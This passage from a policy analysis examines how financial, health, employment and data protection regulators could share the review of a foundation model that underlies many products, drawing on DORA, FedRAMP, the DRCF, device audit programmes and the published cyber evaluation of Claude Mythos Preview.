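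Before the 2026 amendments, Article 77 let equality bodies and data protection authorities ask a product's maker or deployer directly for the documents that the AI Act requires. They now ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the firm if it doesn't have them.

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed this proposal's single point of contact because it would reduce the burden on companies. They also warned that sending every request through another authority could be less efficient. They wanted market surveillance authorities to pass requests on without judging whether they were necessary or proportionate, and they asked for clearer rules on cross-border requests.

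The legislators addressed some of these concerns. Market surveillance authorities must act "without undue delay", and data protection authorities keep their own powers to demand information from companies. But the text does not specify who decides whether a request is necessary, and it includes no procedure for an Italian equality body to obtain documents held in Spain.

Under an older paragraph of Article 77, which the amendments left in place, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk product if the documents don't show whether its maker or deployer has infringed fundamental rights law. The authority must involve the equality body closely in the test. This may prove more useful than access to documents, because a body with no engineers could get the CV-screening tool tested on the questions it cares about.

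British and American laws create similar obstacles. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an official at the Financial Conduct Authority who passes on a firm's confidential information commits an offence unless the firm consents or a specific exception applies. US law forbids the FDA to reveal trade secrets outside its department, with narrow exceptions, so a bank examiner could not normally read about M's architecture in the FDA's files, even if both agencies wanted this. The developer's consent would remove the obstacle in most of these cases.

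### Forums of regulators

In a forum, regulators meet regularly but keep their separate powers. One example is the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which began in July 2020 as a voluntary body. Its four members are Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), according to the FCA's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* page. The DRCF's founding document, also titled *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, describes a non-statutory body that makes no decisions and gives its members no formal advice or direction.

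The members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) mostly think through issues together. For a year from April 2024, the forum ran an advice service that gave firms a single informal answer to a question concerning at least two members. In March 2026 it published a paper on AI agents, which Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises. A single agent can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once. In June 2026 the DRCF (2026) reported on sessions in which the members compared how they use generative AI in their own work.

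These exchanges are useful because regulators can share methods even where the law stops them from sharing files. The data protection regulator could show the financial regulator how to test whether a tool's results change when the same applications arrive in a different order, without revealing anything about the HR firm.

The forum lacks several regulators with an interest in the products built on M. The financial regulator and the data protection regulator could discuss the loan assistant there, but the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the bank's soundness, is not a member. The data protection regulator is the only member with an obvious interest in the triage tool and the two hiring tools, since the device regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission are not members either.

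Similar forums elsewhere have similar members.

| Country | Forum | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Digital Regulation Cooperation Platform | Regulators for competition and consumers, data protection, financial markets and media |
| Australia | Digital Platform Regulators Forum | Regulators for competition and consumers, communications, online safety and privacy |
| Ireland | Digital Regulators Group | Regulators for competition and consumers, communications, media and data protection |

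Governments set up these forums mainly to deal with online platforms, which explains their membership. British health bodies have their own AI and Digital Regulations Service, which pools guidance from the device regulator and three other health organisations. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is voluntary, so it could add a health regulator and an equality regulator without a new law. The new members would still have to follow their own secrecy rules, so they could discuss M in general terms but not always the evidence about it.

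The US came closest to a forum of regulators in April 2023, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's civil rights division issued a joint statement. They promised to enforce existing law against biased automated systems. The group included an employment regulator, but the statement only declared the agencies' intent and did not set up a forum.

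### A lead overseer for shared suppliers

Financial regulators have gone further and appointed one authority to examine a supplier on behalf of many. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, the authorities considered a supplier's importance to the financial system, how easily firms could replace it, how concentrated its customers' dependence is and the services it provides.

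One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, carry out inspections and impose daily penalties on a supplier that refuses to cooperate. It issues its conclusions as recommendations, which the supplier may decline to follow if it gives reasons. National supervisors tell the financial firms they oversee about the risks the lead overseer identified. As a last resort, they can require a bank to stop using the supplier.

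The authorities announced their first list of nineteen companies in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PwC Legal names the companies, which include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom. None of the nineteen mainly develops foundation models. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft make models, but the authorities designated them as general technology suppliers.

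DORA could therefore apply to M indirectly. If the bank buys M through a cloud host on the list, the overseer can examine the host's security, recovery plans and use of subcontractors, which may include M's developer. If the bank buys access directly from the developer, no lead overseer is involved.

Specialist AI developers may soon come under direct oversight. Officials at a meeting on DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that this was likely, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Seyfferth (2026) reported the same expectation in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*. The officials would not need a new law, because DORA's broad definition of a technology service covers selling access to a model over the internet. A developer can also ask to be designated, but it has little reason to do so unless its bank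 customers insist.

Designating a supplier as critical may give supervisors less control than it appears to. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports a concern that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. M's developer would pose the same problem if its European subsidiary only sold access and the engineers, test records and model weights stayed in California. DORA requires a critical supplier from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary in the EU, but this doesn't move the supplier's engineers there.

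In the UK, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported in November that nine firms had been designated. BlackRock and Bloomberg supply many other financial firms with investment software and market data. The Treasury could designate M's developer on the same basis if enough banks came to depend on M and its failure could threaten financial stability.

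In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The agencies jointly examine large suppliers and give the client banks a report. They don't publish a list of the suppliers they examine, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes a model developer. The Act mentions clerical, bookkeeping, statistical and similar functions, and a developer could dispute whether drafting a loan recommendation is one of them. The credit union regulator has lacked this power since Congress let its temporary authority expire at the end of 2001, so a credit union gets less protection than a bank that uses the same loan assistant.

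All three regimes can reveal how many firms depend on one supplier, but they mainly assess whether the service keeps running and stays secure. An overseer could certify that M's developer has excellent backups even if M still misread dates. The results are also shared only within finance, so a hospital that uses the same cloud host would not receive them from the lead overseer.

### One technical body that tests for everyone

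Another approach is for one expert body to test the model and give the results to every supervisor. The release of Claude Mythos Preview showed how this can work. The model could find security flaws in software and carry out attacks that exploit several of them in sequence. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, so supervisors outside that group couldn't test it.

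The UK's AI Security Institute did have access and published an evaluation on 13 April. Staff of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describe the results in *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026). The institute tests models on 95 hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the model must exploit a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden token. Mythos succeeded in 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model. Mythos also made ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and took over the whole network in some of them.

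Financial authorities responded quickly. By 15 April, Reuters was reporting that the European Central Bank would question banks about the risks. On 19 May, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors promised to share information better, identify best practices and map the cyber risks that AI models pose. On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged leaders to fix software flaws faster and leave fewer systems exposed to attack.

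These authorities received different kinds of information. The institute had the model and its own test records. Aldasoro and colleagues worked from the institute's published scores and mention no financial supervisor that tested Mythos. Central banks asked the banks about their exposure, so they learned about the banks but not about the model. Health and employment regulators had no part in the G7 statement, although hospitals and employers run software with similar flaws. These regulators could read the public scores and the general advice.

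Public scores alone were useful for this question. A model's ability to attack a network depends mostly on the model, so one test can inform every supervisor. Aldasoro and colleagues also estimate that a full attack would cost about $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Mythos, and as little as $50 to $100 with some cheaper models. A health regulator can use that estimate as easily as a banking supervisor can. Whether an attack on a particular bank would succeed depends on that bank's defences, which the institute did not test.

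A score without the underlying records can also mislead. On 30 April the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had passed 71.4% of the expert tasks, 2.8 percentage points more than Mythos. Even if all 95 tasks had been at expert level, the difference would amount to fewer than three tasks. A supervisor who saw only the percentages might conclude that GPT-5.5 was clearly more dangerous. The records would let the supervisor check which tasks each model had solved and how consistently.

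Aldasoro and colleagues give an economic reason for sharing evaluations. When many firms use the same software, the firm that finds a flaw gains less from disclosing it than the other firms gain combined, so firms will look for flaws too rarely. Supervisors face the same problem. An employment regulator that spent six months testing M would pay for all of the testing, while the banking and health regulators would get much of the benefit.

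In the US, the predecessor of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence set up a task force in November 2024 to coordinate research and testing with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Its founding members did not include a banking, employment or medical device regulator. The center has reportedly stopped publishing its research, so a sector supervisor may not get even the kind of summary that the British institute released.

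The British institute could add tests that matter to sector supervisors, such as how M reads dates or handles hidden instructions in documents. Each new test would take staff away from work on cyberattacks, so the supervisors would probably have to help pay for it.

### Accepting another authority's result by default

The US government has tried a stronger form of sharing for cloud security. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011, a cloud company goes through one security assessment that federal agencies can reuse. Congress wrote this principle into law in 2022, so an agency must presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for its own decision. The agency remains responsible for its own security, and government policy lets it ask for more if it can show a need or if the package has serious deficiencies.

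Under a presumption like FedRAMP's, the second regulator in the triage example would have to justify doing extra work, rather than justify relying on the first regulator's result.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed sometimes used cloud services without a FedRAMP authorization. A presumption in favour of a shared assessment reduces duplicate work only if agencies use that assessment instead of doing their own.

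A shared assessment can miss problems that a user's own monitoring catches. In 2023, hackers linked to China read email at the State and Commerce departments through Microsoft's cloud service, which FedRAMP had authorized. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs than many customers received and had written its own alert. Its monitoring also protected other agencies that had relied on the same authorization. A hospital using the triage tool would likewise need its own monitoring, however good the shared review of M had been.

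FedRAMP began giving priority to conversational AI services in August 2025, and some foundation models now reach federal agencies through it. The assessment covers the security of the service, so an agency that wanted to use such a model to rank job applications would still have to test the rankings.

Medical device regulators share audits in a similar way. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which began regular operation in 2017, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US. Private organisations carry out the audits, and the regulators assess those organisations. Canada has required such audits for most devices since 2019. The FDA accepts them in place of its routine inspections but can still inspect a company when it suspects a problem.

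The manufacturer pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, though the regulators can withdraw the auditor's recognition. The programme covers how a company works, not whether a particular device is accurate. A comparable audit of M's developer could check how it names versions, records failures and tells customers about updates. These practices are the same for every product built on M, so one audit could serve the banking, health and employment regulators. Each regulator would still have to test the products in its own sector.

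### A master file open to several agencies

The FDA's proposed master file would let several device makers refer to one confidential file about M. In a broader version, which does not exist anywhere, the developer would submit one file for several regulators to read, with a common part and separate parts for particular uses.

| Part of the file | Contents | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Common part | Versions, sources of training data, known faults, plans for updates | Every participating regulator |
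| Health part | Results on medical questions, by patient group | Device regulators |
| Credit part | Errors in reading financial documents | Banking and consumer regulators |
| Hiring part | Changes in ranking when only the applicant's identity changes | Employment and data protection regulators |
| Register | Products that refer to the file, with the M version each one uses | Every participating regulator |

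The register would matter most when a supervisor finds a fault in the model, because that supervisor would not otherwise know whom to warn. Suppose the device regulator confirms that M misreads dates. It adds the fault to the common part, and the register shows that the loan assistant and the CV-screening tool use the same version of M. The supervisors of those two products receive a notice that day and can ask the bank and the HR firm to test for the fault.

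Regulators could start the file without new legislation if the developer consented to each agency's access. A contract or written undertaking could set out what each agency may do with the information. But the developer could refuse to file, leave out information unfavorable to M, or withdraw if an agency began an investigation. The arrangement would not include any testing of M, so the file's quality would depend on the developer's own work. Regulators could reduce that weakness by adding their own findings, but the secrecy rules would then apply to those findings.

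### What a shared review of the model would save

Suppose 40 products run on M. Reviewing M takes one reviewer six months, and reviewing each product takes another two. If the supervisors work separately, they need:

40 × (6 + 2) = 320 reviewer-months

If one team reviews M for everybody and the supervisors review only the products, they need:

6 + (40 × 2) = 86 reviewer-months

The shared review saves 234 months, or 73% of the work. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, since each supervisor also has to read the shared review and check that it applies to the product's version and configuration. If that takes half a month per product, the total rises to 106 months, which is still a third of the original figure.

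The saving is much smaller when the product needs a lot of review. If each review of a medical product took 20 months because it involved a clinical study, separate reviews would take 1,040 months and a shared review would reduce this to 806, a saving of less than a quarter. Supervisors of hiring and lending tools would benefit most from sharing, because they often have few engineers and no clinical studies to read.

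Updates increase the benefit of sharing. Suppose the developer releases two new versions of M in a year, and each requires three months of work on the model and half a month on each product. Separate reviews would add 280 months of work (2 × 40 × 3.5), while a shared review would add 46 months (2 × (3 + 40 × 0.5)). Without a shared review, supervisors with limited staff would probably skip some of the updates.

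### What one mistaken review would do

Suppose M has a serious fault, and a review of M has a 60% chance of finding it. If one team does the review, there is a 40% chance that all 40 products go on sale with the fault. If each product serves 50,000 people a year and the fault harms one in 1,000, it harms 2,000 people a year across all 40 products.

If 40 supervisors review M separately without communicating, each misses the fault 40% of the time, so on average 16 of the products would go on sale with the fault. One shared review gives the same average, but it results in either 40 faulty products or none. With separate reviews, some supervisors almost always find the fault and can warn the others. The extra 234 months therefore add protection only if the supervisors have a way to share what they find.

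Even then, the extra reviews may add little if every supervisor tests only in English, as in the earlier example of hidden instructions. Forty such reviews would still miss the fault about 25% of the time, even with perfect communication. Two shared teams, one of them testing in other languages, would miss it 20% of the time and need 92 reviewer-months (2 × 6 + 40 × 2) instead of 320.

A second team with different methods is therefore a better use of money than 38 more teams with the same methods. A shared review can also report a fault that M does not have. In that case, 40 makers may have to delay their products, and a hospital may go without a triage tool that would have helped its patients. The makers and M's developer should be able to challenge the finding before supervisors act on it, except where people are in immediate danger.

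### Objections to sharing

Supervisors may lose their independence if they rely on each other's work. This is a particular concern for data protection authorities, which EU law requires to act with complete independence. Reading another body's test results doesn't breach that duty as long as the authority can reject them. But an authority that no longer employs people who can test a model will find it hard to disagree with a shared review, whatever its legal powers. Each authority should therefore keep enough staff to repeat a sample of the tests. An authority that never had such staff has little independence to lose, and a shared review would give it evidence it could not get otherwise.

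A pass could also lead people to check less. The HR firm might advertise that "regulators have approved" M, and employers might conclude that its rankings are fair. Supervisors can reduce this risk by publishing the faults they found, the tests they ran and the questions they did not examine, and by letting the finding expire when the developer retires or changes the version. They could also forbid firms to use the finding in advertising. Some customers will still read a shared review as a guarantee. FedRAMP leaves each agency responsible for its own security, and the same rule would suit banks, hospitals and employers.

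The objection about candour is harder to answer. Suppose M's developer knows that the model handles paediatric doses badly. The developer might tell the FDA in confidence if the FDA will use the information only to review devices. It will be more careful if a data protection authority, a foreign competitor's regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer could eventually read the same document. Purpose limits such as Article 75a(8) exist partly to protect such openness.

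The objection that sharing makes developers less candid is weaker where the law compels them to answer. The AI Office can fine a developer that gives incorrect information, so a developer risks a fine if it leaves out a known fault to keep other supervisors from learning of it. Sharing also saves the developer from answering the same questions for several authorities.

Where disclosure is voluntary, supervisors would do better to share findings than whole files, and to promise that no authority will fine the developer on the basis of its own admissions. Aldasoro and colleagues similarly suggest that information-sharing on cyber threats may need stronger legal protections and more reciprocity. The drawback is that an authority might learn of a breach it can't punish without separate evidence. The promise should not restrict warnings about serious danger. M's developer could then report the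 paediatric results to the FDA without fearing a fine for the admission, and the FDA could still warn other regulators whose children's hospitals were using the same version of M.
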